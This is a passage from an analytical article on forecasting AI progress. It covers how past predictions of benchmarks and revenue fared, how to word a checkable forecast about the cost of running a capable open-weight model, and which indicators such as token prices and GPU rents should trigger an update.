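| Combined OpenAI and Anthropic revenue (superforecasters) | $90 billion a year by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
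| AI solves a famous open maths problem (AI researchers) | About 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd made most of these errors too, and explains that progress had sped up in 2024 and it was unclear whether the faster trend would last. Todd's forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster trend continued. Not all forecasts were too low. Todd's prediction of $225 billion in revenue by the end of 2026 may prove too high, and most forecasters correctly expected little effect on GDP or employment by now.

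Forecasts for 2025 alone were more accurate. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The large miss was on Cybench, where the median was 20 percentage points too low. Cybench tests hacking skill, so this error is a particular concern for forecasts of misuse.

Almost none of these scores concern prices. Farmer and Lafond mention one relevant case: for several decades, experts' forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power were too low by roughly a factor of three. Capabilities can therefore arrive earlier than forecasters expect while costs stay higher than they expect. A forecaster who raises every input to correct for the recent record assumes that prices behave like benchmark scores.

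### Wording a forecast that can be checked

Nobody will be able to count the engineers who could have paid for a run in December 2028. A checkable forecast therefore has to concern the prices, success rates and release dates that produce the count. For example:

There is a 53% chance that, on December 5, 2028, at least one provider will list prices for an open-weight model with a METR 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours at which 25.92 million output tokens, 64.8 million new input tokens and 583.2 million cached input tokens cost less than $62.50 in total.

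The limit of $62.50 per run equals $500 for eight runs. The statement specifies the date, the amount of text, the capability and who measures it. It also needs a rule for missing data, because METR rarely tests open-weight models. The forecaster could name a substitute benchmark now or declare that the question will be void if the data are missing.

The forecast for private runs can be settled with a price index. Silicon Data publishes a daily rental index for the B300. SemiAnalysis updates its indexes hourly and combines prices from clouds, marketplaces and surveys of contracts, but they cover only the H100, A100 and B200. Silicon Data's token-price index could not settle the example because the mix of models behind it changes.

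The State of AI Report, an annual review, publishes about ten falsifiable predictions for the following year and grades them in the next edition. Of 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025, 33 were right, 13 partly right and 23 wrong. The success rate is 48% if partly right predictions get no credit and 57% if they get half, so a forecaster should decide in advance how to score them. A forecaster who gives probabilities also needs many graded predictions, since a single outcome is little evidence of whether 53% was a good estimate.

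### When to update

If a forecaster sets triggers in advance, later results are harder to explain away. The trigger levels below are judgements based on the central case.

| Indicator | Value in late 2026 | Trigger | Input to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of the reference run's tokens, same capability | $505 | Below $150 or still above $505 in June 2027 | Yearly fall in cost |
| B300 rent per chip-hour | $10.85 | Up or down by 40% for three months | Cost of a private run |
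| Time since the last strong open-weight release | About one month | More than ten months | Chance that open releases stop |
| METR time horizon of a new open-weight model | Assumed to be 16 hours | Any robust measurement | Runs per success |
| Model on one gaming card with a 16-hour horizon | None known | First confirmed case | Private and hosted costs |

If the first indicator falls by a factor of three each year, it would be near $290 in June 2027, so reaching either of its triggers would be a clear departure from the trend.

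Changes in supply can give earlier warning of changes in rents. Epoch AI reports that the computing power of Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, the AI chips it makes with Google, doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to the equivalent of 2 million H100s. In late November, The Information reported falling rental rates while EconoTimes reported rising ones. Conflicting reports like these are a reason to wait for more data before changing the forecast.

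Extrapolating from a single month can be very misleading. If average token prices fell by 39% every month, as they did in November, they would fall nearly 380-fold in a year.

Even a full year of data should move the estimated trend only part of the way toward the new rate. Suppose the cost of the same capability falls tenfold during 2027, and the usual yearly shock is 0.7, the middle of the range from Farmer and Lafond's fits. Weighting the new result and the earlier estimate by their precision would raise the expected yearly fall from threefold to about fivefold. This kind of compromise made Todd's forecasts too slow when the faster trend continued. If the cause of the fall is known and likely to persist, such as a new model design that other developers can copy, the forecaster has reason to raise the estimate further.
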